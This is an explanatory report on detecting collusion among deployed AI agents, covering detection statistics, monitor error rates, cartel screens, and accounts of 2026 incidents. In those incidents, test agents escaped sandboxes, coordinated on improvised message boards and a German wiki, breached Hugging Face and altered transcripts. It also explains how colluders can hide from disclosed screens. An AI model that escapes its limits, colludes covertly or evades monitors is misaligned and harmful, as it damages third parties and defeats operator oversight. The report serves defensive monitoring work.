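# How operators can notice when deployed AI agents coordinate against third parties

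## What counts as agents coordinating against outsiders, and what can an operator see?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by reading information, choosing an action, carrying it out through other software and reacting to the result. A deployed agent does this in real use, where its actions affect actual money or computer systems. Firms often run several agents side by side, and agents from different firms meet in markets and on shared websites. In these settings, agents can come to act together in ways that harm someone outside the system, even though no person told them to. Competition authorities know a similar detection problem from cartels, but AI agents can leave records that cartel investigators never had, including the numerical state of the model at the moment it acted.

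Suppose a town buys road salt through an online procurement platform, where four suppliers use agents to bid for the contract and the lowest bid wins. If the agents settle into a pattern that keeps the lowest bid high, the town pays more than it would under competition. The town is the third party, meaning a person or organisation outside the agents' system who bears the harm. An operator is whoever runs the agents, or the platform they act on, and can read at least some of their records, so the suppliers and the platform are all operators. The example is hypothetical, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *AI and collusion* (2026), describes bid rigging in public procurement as a significant area of risk and reports using new data analysis and AI techniques to help detect it.

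### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose the four agents' bids rise together over a month. This may be permitted teamwork: two of the suppliers may have formed an open joint venture, which the platform's rules allow, and their agents are sharing costs and dividing the work as intended. Many multi-agent systems are designed for cooperation, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the boundary between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem.

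In explicit collusion, the parties settle on a common course by exchanging messages or passing information through an intermediary. In a 2016 case that the CMA recounts, two online sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Agents that write to each other in ordinary language could make such an agreement themselves.

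Agents can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages. Each agent watches the others' bids and reacts to them. If every agent has learned that a low bid today brings low bids from its rivals tomorrow, all of them may keep bidding high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found something like this among pricing agents that run on language models. Pairs of similar agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices above the competitive level, by 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 per cent with a recent closed-source model. The effect weakened when the two agents differed.

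Agents may also act alike because the same thing influences all of them. If the four suppliers rent one model, give it similar prompts and feed it the same market data, their bids can move together even though no agent responds to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that two decisions cannot become correlated without some transfer of information, but the information may come from a common cause and need not pass between the agents. *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (OECD, 2025) summarises a related distinction from a 2019 study by the French and German competition authorities. A shared pricing algorithm can align rivals through its code, by applying a similar method for each of them, or through its data, by pooling their information or passing it on.

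The law treats these cases very differently. In the EU, a prohibited agreement requires some communication and a "meeting of minds", and the OECD notes that parallel conduct without any agreement or contact generally breaks no antitrust law. The CMA may have more room to act, since its market investigations can remedy coordination without establishing whether an understanding was tacit or explicit. The OECD later suggested that authorities may need to assess a system's design and oversight, and not rely solely on evidence of explicit intent.

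Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition of collusion, though the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Requiring intent is awkward when a definition has to cover machines, since it is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) define collusion as members of a group communicating, which includes observing one another's past actions, and then taking actions that an outside party such as the operator classes as harmful. This definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. It also doesn't require the colluders to gain, because it is unclear that language models have consistent preferences. Rose and colleagues argue that the harm to the outsider was what mattered in the 2026 incident in which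 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. Ideally they would also require that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication, but checking this means running events again with the message removed, which an operator cannot always do.

For operators, a workable and slightly wider definition of collusion is coordination among agents that serves their own objectives at the expense of a third party or against the operator's intent. An objective can be just the score that a task rewards, so the agents need not want anything.

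### Emergent and instructed collusion

Collusion is emergent when it arises from incentives or training, without an instruction to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) gives an example from an environment that Shi and colleagues designed, in which two agents check each other's programming work. An agent may accept its partner's work only on the basis of the complete log, which is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. The channel between them carries only 200 characters at a time for two rounds, so the agents must reject the work to comply with the rule. However, the reward usually favours acceptance, and over repeated episodes the agents come to accept each other's summaries. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues saw this in 94 per cent of runs across ten models.

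Collusion is instructed when experimenters tell agents to collude, as in NARCBench, a benchmark built by Rose and colleagues. Four agents on a committee vote between two options. In half of the runs, the experimenters tell some of the agents to covertly steer the vote towards the worse option, and give them a private channel in which to plan.

Most of the data researchers use to test monitors comes from instructed collusion, because an experimenter who assigns the roles knows who the colluders are, can run the same scenario with and without them, and can produce as many cases as the test needs. Emergent cases have no labels showing who colluded, and they can be hard to interpret. In the work-checking environment, Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive but could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or judged badly. An agent put the coordination into words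 in only 2 of the 229. The count also depends on the rule used, since Rose and colleagues counted a round as soon as one agent colluded, whereas Cahyono counts an episode only when both agents accept.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) examined how developers tested two published monitors. In those tests, the experimenters gave secret instructions to all of the colluders and to none of the honest agents. A monitor that merely recognised such instructions would therefore have seemed to detect collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a secret channel but no hidden goal. It uses the term "unprompted collusion" for cases where the agents begin to favour a goal of their own over the common task, and reports a propensity to do this in most of the models tested. Yet in one of its example messages, an agent claims a task that suits its skills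 and proposes to avoid duplicated effort, which would pass for teamwork on most platforms.

### The detection problem

An operator who watches a group of *n* agents has to choose between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis nobody in the group colludes. Under the alternative some subgroup does, and the operator knows neither its members, nor its size, nor when it began. With *C* for the set of colluders, Mohsin and Rahman write this as:

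- H₀: *C* is empty.
- H₁: *C* contains at least one agent and at most *n* − 1, colluding from some round *r*₀ on.

They allow a lone colluder because a single agent can carry the hidden instruction in their experiments. Rose and colleagues consider only groups of two or more, and *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such groups. Four agents can form 11, eight can form 247, and twenty can form more than a million.

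The right statistic also depends on how the colluders behave, which the operator does not know either. The single highest score over time is the best evidence if they deviate rarely but strongly, while the sum of the scores is better if they deviate slightly but constantly. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful in every case and think it likely that none exists.

To test for coordination, an operator needs a null model, which describes how the data would look if the agents were not coordinating against outsiders. This model is hard to build because honest agents behave in many ways. Among honest agents, Mohsin and Rahman include agents that coordinate in private for an honest purpose, agents that are instructed to collude and refuse, agents that openly state a preference, and groups under open cost pressure to choose what the colluders would have chosen. An operator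 who has calibrated a monitor only on quiet, independent agents should expect false alarms from all of these.

Examining the agents one at a time doesn't help either. Suppose two agents bid for the salt contract over many tenders, and each one's bids are spread evenly between £100 and £200 a tonne. If they bid independently, the lower bid averages about £133. If their bids always match, it averages £150, and the town pays an eighth more. Each agent's own bids have the same average and spread in both cases.

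Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove a general version for auctions in which the highest bid wins and the seller bears the loss. If agents coordinate only through the part of their bids that public information does not explain, and their shared signal is fresh in every round, any test confined to one agent's history flags colluders exactly as often as honest bidders, however long the history. A shared signal that persists from round to round does leave a trace in each agent's history, and a test that compares agents with one another can find dependence between their bids. But dependence alone does not show that the agents coordinated, since Xu and colleagues measured some between deployments of one model that had exchanged no messages.

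The difficulty extends beyond bidding. Mohsin and Rahman describe 2026 work in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several instances of a model. Monitors that checked one instance at a time missed the attack, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

### Who can see what

Operators can gather evidence in four ways. A screen is a statistic, calculated from actions such as prices, bids and votes, that flags conduct for closer investigation. A counterfactual test checks whether agents act differently when one condition changes, such as the partner or the channel. Investigators of human cartels have few comparable tests because, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out, researchers can reset and perturb AI agents in ways that are impossible with human subjects. A communication audit reviews agents' messages, shared files and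 stated reasoning, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a property of what the model is doing.

Access to this evidence varies with the observer's position.

| Evidence | Laboratory running its own models | Firm using a model through an interface | Platform hosting other firms' agents | Regulator or victim |
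|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (screens) | Yes, for its own agents | Yes, for its own agents; rivals' actions only where public | Yes, for every agent on the platform | Regulator: public data, or records it can compel. Victim: its own transactions |
| Responses to changed conditions (counterfactual tests) | Yes, including changes to the model | Yes, by changing prompts, memory or partners | In part: it can change its own rules but cannot reset the agents | Regulator: fully only with access to the system. Victim: at most by test purchases |
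| Messages and reasoning (communication audits) | Yes | Messages, yes; reasoning only as far as the provider returns it | Only messages that pass through the platform | Regulator: through legal powers. Victim: rarely |
| Internal activity (activation probes) | Yes | No, unless the firm runs an open-weight model itself | No | Only with the help of whoever runs the model |

A single party can rarely both inspect the agents and see how all of them behave together. A laboratory can look inside its own agents but may never see the rival bids it would need to interpret their conduct. The procurement platform sees all four suppliers' bids, and so the joint pattern, but cannot see what produced them.

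Regulators can see more if they compel a firm to give them access to its system. The OECD notes that they can then test the software directly, review its code and analyse its inputs and outputs. Without access, they can still collect published prices automatically or enlist consumers as "mystery shoppers". When the Italian competition authority examined from outside how Amazon chose which seller's offer to feature, it could only observe the algorithm's responses to controlled inputs. Those responses may not reveal how the algorithm works as a whole or how it will behave after further learning.

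Even an operator with full access cannot safely rely on one kind of evidence. Nakamura and colleagues compared agents' conversations with their actions and found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude and then often chose harmless actions. They also found hidden collusion, which showed in only one of the two records. An operator who checked only the messages would have flagged plans that were never carried out and missed harm that the agents had not discussed.

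### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose an operator tries a monitor on 1,000 groups of agents, of which 100 are colluding. The numbers are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive groups | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest groups | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of collusive cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases in which it raises an alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are collusive, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent. The base rate depends on the setting, not the monitor, and in an experiment the experimenter chooses it.

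Recall also depends on what the tester counts as a collusive case. Mohsin and Rahman distinguish counting only successful collusion from counting every attempt. They also distinguish scores the monitor computes before the group votes from those it computes afterwards, when the data already include the result. They consider recall informative only when it covers every attempt and uses scores computed before the vote.

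Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more colluders but also flags more honest groups. Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random collusive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On a set of tasks unlike those in its training data, the best method that Rose and colleagues tried had an AUROC well above chance but caught only 38 per cent of collusive cases at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That set contained only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have been a rate of nearly 3 per cent, and the 1 per cent limit allowed none.

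## How were the agent incidents of 2026 discovered?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack on an improvised message board, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another such messages since May. OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble four times before they connected the company's agents to the break-in. Meanwhile, other OpenAI agents had turned an old German wiki into a message board. The public learned about this only in September, from outside researchers.

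### From the first note to the break-in

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most of the agents were meant to work alone, and many had no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the server asking others to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun to write their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the server, so an alarm for unauthorised access would not have flagged these first exchanges.

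The table shows what OpenAI's staff noticed over the next ten weeks. Its sources are the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

| Date | What staff saw | What they concluded | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | They did not yet understand what this meant for containment | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
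| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections | The activity came from an evaluation, which on-call staff advised they need not stop | Agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the day before |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed under heavy agent traffic | Agents had compromised the server, so staff took it offline and rebuilt it | The significance of the agents' messages to one another |
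| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cybersecurity evaluations could resume | Agents regained internet access just after midnight (UTC) and had a new board that afternoon |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to check whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | The intruders were OpenAI's own agents |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | The activity came from an evaluation, and staff began stopping those runs | The connection to Hugging Face, which emerged a day later |
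| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | The two companies were probably investigating the same incident | The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier |

The responders on 27 June had the best chance to prevent the attack, which came two weeks later. They had traced the port sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. They had also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. Agents taking a hacking test will produce hostile-looking traffic, which may be why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. But agents with separate tasks were also pooling their efforts, which was unusual. OpenAI has since begun writing escalation rules that cover unauthorised coordination.

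On 5 July the responders correctly treated the outage as a server compromise. They removed the shared login, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. The agents that came back on 7 July still had very hard tasks and a shared server. During the weeks when the old board existed, OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the later activity. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

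Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion through a correlation among its security signals, which it uses language models to sort. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. From this analysis, Hugging Face could tell that a large group of automated agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on or who operated them.

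OpenAI could see the agents and Hugging Face could see the damage, but neither could identify the incident until they exchanged information directly. OpenAI had found the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

### The scale of the coordination

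OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these evaluations.

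Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. An operator who reviewed the server once a week could have missed the whole episode, from the first message on 8 July to the last intrusion on 13 July.

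The agents also divided up the work. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of finishing their task but would give the rest useful information. Such sacrifices are hard to explain if each agent is working only for its own score. They are probably better evidence of coordination than heavy traffic, which many independent agents could also produce.

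The researchers' inquiry was limited to six days at OpenAI, extended from a planned two. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They therefore could not check how OpenAI handled the warnings in May, June and early July, so that part of the timeline relies on OpenAI's own account.

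Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms and allowing data from only one week. Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

Some of the data was missing too. The researchers estimate they had a bit over 90 per cent of the participating agents' activity on the board, and agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time.

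The basic counts are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were trying to do. A simple text search for agents that had used the board returned 1,196 transcripts, close to the estimate of 1,200. But accounts of particular agents' reasoning often depend on summaries that another AI agent wrote and nobody fully checked.

### Tasks that no model had solved

One warning sign was available before the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

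A plausible reason for this is that an agent that cannot find a legitimate solution keeps looking for other options, and its search can lead it to shared infrastructure and other agents. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to do more reasoning. The first note in May fits this explanation, since the agent that wrote it needed a file it had no permitted way to get.

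Some of the tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22 per cent of tasks OpenAI's models had never solved, possibly because models sometimes reach the right answer by a route the creators did not intend. A list of unsolved tasks may leave out some that are impossible to solve as intended.

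The 93 per cent figure describes the tasks on the board, so it is little help in estimating how many agents with unsolved tasks went on to coordinate. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread the tasks evenly among them. About 4,400 agents would have had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 participants were among them, nearly three quarters of the 4,400 would not have taken part. If every agent with an unsolved task had triggered an alarm, most of the alarms would have been false.

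The sign is more useful for deciding where to look. Before starting a run, an operator can list the tasks that no model has solved, then read more of the records from the agents assigned to them. But OpenAI calculated the 93 per cent figure only after it knew about the board, and nobody has shown that the same sign would predict coordination in another setting.

### The German wiki

The main account of the wiki incident is collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site. The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking up facts on the web. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them, yet they found a way to post and used the wiki to share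 answers and ways around their restrictions.

The agents first managed to post on DSE wiki, a volunteer-run site, on 24 May, and initially they mainly left lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they began to write to one another directly. So many posts were easy to spot, because the wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. By 19 June the site's administrator was deleting the agents' pages. One agent noticed the deletions and set up a backup page meant to survive longer.

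Von Arx and her co-authors had to infer who ran the agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Neither clue was conclusive, because anyone can choose an account name and Azure has many other customers. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

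Von Arx and her co-authors also inferred that OpenAI had known about the wiki in June. Internet addresses associated with OpenAI first visited it on 21 June. The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the site. The agents might have stopped because their run had ended. The visits on 26 June are harder to explain unless someone at OpenAI had noticed the posts, but they don't show who the visitors were or whom they told.

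If the inference is right, people at OpenAI were looking at one improvised message board on 26 June. A day later, responders there found another and let the evaluation continue. Von Arx and her co-authors think the two groups of agents were probably separate, so stopping one would not have stopped the other. But a responder who knew about both boards would have had more reason to see a pattern.

In response to the report, OpenAI classified the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning the agents had not followed human intentions. Nolan notes that the company's statement did not say what it had known or when. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives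 had pressed them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into either category. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

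By then outsiders had found more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a school teacher, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On several text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics. Some of the activity fell outside the period the first report covered. Thirty edits to a wiki are easier to overlook than thousands, and the researchers found these only because they were already searching for traces of the agents.

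### What set off the alarms

At OpenAI, a port sweep, an overloaded server and unusual account requests set off alarms. None of these alarms was a test for whether the agents were working together. Responders discovered the coordination when they investigated what had caused the alarms, and on 27 June they did not stop the run even after discovering it. OpenAI says that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack.

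A later case partly follows the pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of AI models, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Staff discovered the coordination only when they reviewed the runs. An agent had also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Coordination was a small part of this incident, since most of the harmful activity came from a single agent.

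Outsiders noticed early in all of these cases. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. The wiki's administrator was deleting pages at least two days before the first visit from an address linked to OpenAI. In the AISI case, a maintainer of the software project recognised the malicious code and rejected it. But outsiders were not always first. A team inside OpenAI had seen the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

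That team's observation was the earliest warning anyone had, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the board. AISI's response shows how much faster operators can respond when the alarm reaches the right people. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been active since 25 July. AISI attributes the late detection to relying on general security monitoring, which picked up the traffic after the fact, and it is now starting to monitor evaluations as they run.

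The incidents had different causes, and Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against lumping them together, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped from their sandbox, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. At Meta, a testing error put one of its models online, and the model then exploited a flaw at another company. Better containment would have helped at OpenAI, but it would not have stopped agents that had permission to use the internet.

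These cases are also not a representative sample of coordination among agents. People found them because the agents overloaded a server, broke into a company, filled a quiet website with posts or sent data where it should not have gone. Discovering incidents this way misses agents that coordinate without disturbing any computer system. If the four suppliers' agents in the road salt auction learned to keep their bids high, the servers would run normally, the logins would be valid, and the only evidence might be in the bids.

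## What can screens for cartels and market abuse detect?

Competition authorities have searched bids and prices for signs of cartels since at least the 1970s, with poor early results. In that decade, the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate public tenders in which firms had submitted identical bids, but the unit uncovered no conspiracies in six years. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) recounts this and describes how the US Federal Trade Commission monitors petrol for unusually high prices. The anomalies the Commission had found tended to be short-lived or to have an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline.

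A high price is hard to interpret because an authority rarely knows what the competitive price would have been. Later screens therefore rely on other features of the data, such as how much prices move or whether a bidder passes up easy profit.

### Prices that barely move

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues began by studying a collapsed cartel of suppliers that had rigged bids for frozen fish sold to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The records covered the price of perch during and after the conspiracy.

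| Perch, dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After its collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 3.54 | 2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
| Price variation relative to the mean | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Cost variation relative to the mean | 0.158 | 0.224 | +42% |

The price fell by a sixth, but its variation relative to the mean more than quadrupled. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but not nearly enough to explain the change in the price's variation. Cartels have reasons to keep prices steady. Members must coordinate every price change, and customers are less likely to notice a cartel that passes on only part of each change in cost.

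The screen looks for prices that are high and unusually steady. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied it to prices from 1996 to 2002 at 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, and found no clusters of neighbouring stations with such prices. The most variable station had only about one and a half times the relative price variation of the steadiest, a small difference compared with the perch case. Some steady prices may also have had an innocent explanation, since an oil company that owns several stations may set their prices centrally.

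The result could mean that the stations were competing or that the screen had missed a cartel. Nobody could calculate the screen's recall or false-positive rate from one known cartel, and Abrantes-Metz and colleagues were unsure that screening was a good use of an authority's resources. Imhof (2017), in *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, found that the bids in a Swiss cartel's tenders also varied less.

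### Bids that depend on one another

A different approach is to work out how competing firms should bid and test whether they do. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) derives two conditions that are easy to check. Conditional independence means that firms' bids are unrelated once an analyst accounts for all the cost information the firms can see. Exchangeability means that only costs affect how a firm bids, so it should bid as aggressively against one rival as against another with the same costs.

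Bajari and Ye tested firms that seal road surfaces in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota, using 450 bids from the years 1994 to 1998. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, how busy it was, its experience in the state, and the distance and spare capacity of its rivals. For each pair of firms they then took the part of the bids that the prediction left unexplained and calculated its correlation *r* across the *n* auctions in which both had bid. The test statistic is:

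*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) × √(*n* − 3)

If the bids are independent, *z* lies beyond ±1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time. Firms 2 and 4 met in 67 auctions, and their bids had a correlation of −0.52, which gives a *z* of −4.66. The negative sign would fit an arrangement in which one firm bids high whenever the other bids low. Firms 5 and 11 had a far stronger correlation, 0.89, but they met in only four auctions, so their *z* was 1.40 and they passed. Agents that meet rarely could also escape this test.

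Of the 23 pairs of firms with enough shared auctions to test, four failed the independence test and another failed the exchangeability test. About one pair should fail each test by chance alone. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the failing pairs because they rarely bid against each other and worked in different parts of the market. Both remaining pairs included the largest firm, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s.

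Despite these signs of collusion, Bajari and Ye put the probability of the competitive explanation close to 1. They had asked two industry experts what profit margins were realistic, and the margins implied by collusion were much higher than the experts thought plausible. Nobody knows for certain which pairs colluded in those years, so we can't calculate recall or a false-positive rate from this study.

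Bajari and Ye's study does show how easily an analyst can produce false alarms. In their first estimates, many more pairs of firms failed. Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, who pointed out that firms familiar with a state's regulations have an advantage there. Adding a measure of local experience removed many of the failures. An operator who screens agents' bids faces the same problem whenever the agents share information that is missing from the operator's data. Even honest deployments of one model can produce dependent bids. Passing doesn't prove innocence either, because a cartel that includes every bidder may be able to satisfy both conditions.

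### Bids that no competitor would make

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, tried to avoid this dependence on cost data. They studied 7,111 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and 78,272 held by the national infrastructure ministry. For each bid, they calculated the difference from the lowest rival bid as a share of the reserve price, which is the most the buyer would pay. Very few losing bids were just above the winning bid.

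This is odd because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more money and still won. Losing bidders also seem to have missed an opportunity, since many bids were within a few per cent of winning and a modest price cut would have won far more contracts. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, a 2 per cent cut would have raised a bidder's chance of winning from 22.6 to 66.2 per cent.

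Suppose a firm in Tsuchiura bids £100 for work that costs it £90. It has a 22.6 per cent chance of making £10, so its expected profit is £2.26. If it bid £98, it would have a 66.2 per cent chance of making £8, and its expected profit would be £5.30. The higher bid makes sense only if the work costs more than about £97. But when the margin is that thin, raising the bid slightly would increase the firm's profit by a larger proportion, and in Tsuchiura a tiny increase hardly affected the chance of winning. A high cost therefore makes it harder to explain why the firm did not bid more.

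The test combines these conditions to find the largest share of bids that could be competitive, whatever the firms believed. In Tsuchiura, that share was at most 87 per cent when the test covered only small increases in bids. The limit fell to 40 per cent when the test also covered cuts, under the assumption that firms bid at least 2.5 per cent above cost.

Chassang and colleagues then tested the 30 most active firms in each dataset. At least some bids looked uncompetitive for 18 firms in the city auctions and 24 in the national ones. The test is designed so that a competitive firm fails at most 5 per cent of the time, so 30 competitive firms should produce no more than one or two false alarms on average. That limit depends on assumptions, including that winning one contract does not change what the next one costs. A firm that misjudges its rivals can also fail without colluding.

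Recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the colluders. The best evidence comes from four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority investigated. In three of the four, the gap just above the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group had at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

Related tests use near-ties. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes Japanese auctions in which all the first-round bids exceeded a secret reserve price and the firms had to bid again. If the two lowest bids were almost equal, the runner-up in a competitive auction should have had a nearly even chance of bidding lower than the leader in the second round. Yet the leader remained the lower bidder more than 95 per cent of the time, while the second and third firms swapped places about half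 the time. The firms had probably chosen the winner in advance.

The same idea worked on an old cartel whose territory was known. During the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati rigged auctions for school milk so that each kept its existing customers. Under competition, when two bids are nearly equal, the winner should be no more likely than the loser to be the existing supplier. The test rejected competition for the auctions around Cincinnati and did not reject it elsewhere in Ohio. Both results were correct, which is encouraging, but two results are too few to estimate an error rate.

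### What happens when the colluders know

Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) studied how cartels adapt to screening. They prove that if competitive firms always pass a test, the test gives cartels no new ways to sustain collusion. It may also remove some existing ways. This answers an earlier worry that a cartel could use screening to enforce collusion, by threatening to expose any member that cheats on the agreement to an investigation.

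A screen can stop detecting collusion once firms learn how it works. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked rigged. They wrote to a random subset, explaining the test and its result. Afterward, the test no longer flagged the firms that had received the letter, though it still flagged the others. But bid levels had not changed significantly, and a separate test still pointed to collusion, so the firms had apparently kept colluding and hidden the evidence.

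Publicity has sometimes stopped the conduct itself. Kawai and Nakabayashi cite earlier research finding that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange changed their quotes immediately after newspapers reported possible collusion. Banks likewise stopped understating their borrowing costs for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported possible manipulation. Those cases drew unusually strong public attention, and a private warning to an agent's owner would not. A drop in alarms after an operator discloses a screen is therefore poor evidence that the agents have stopped colluding, so it is worth keeping at least one test undisclosed.

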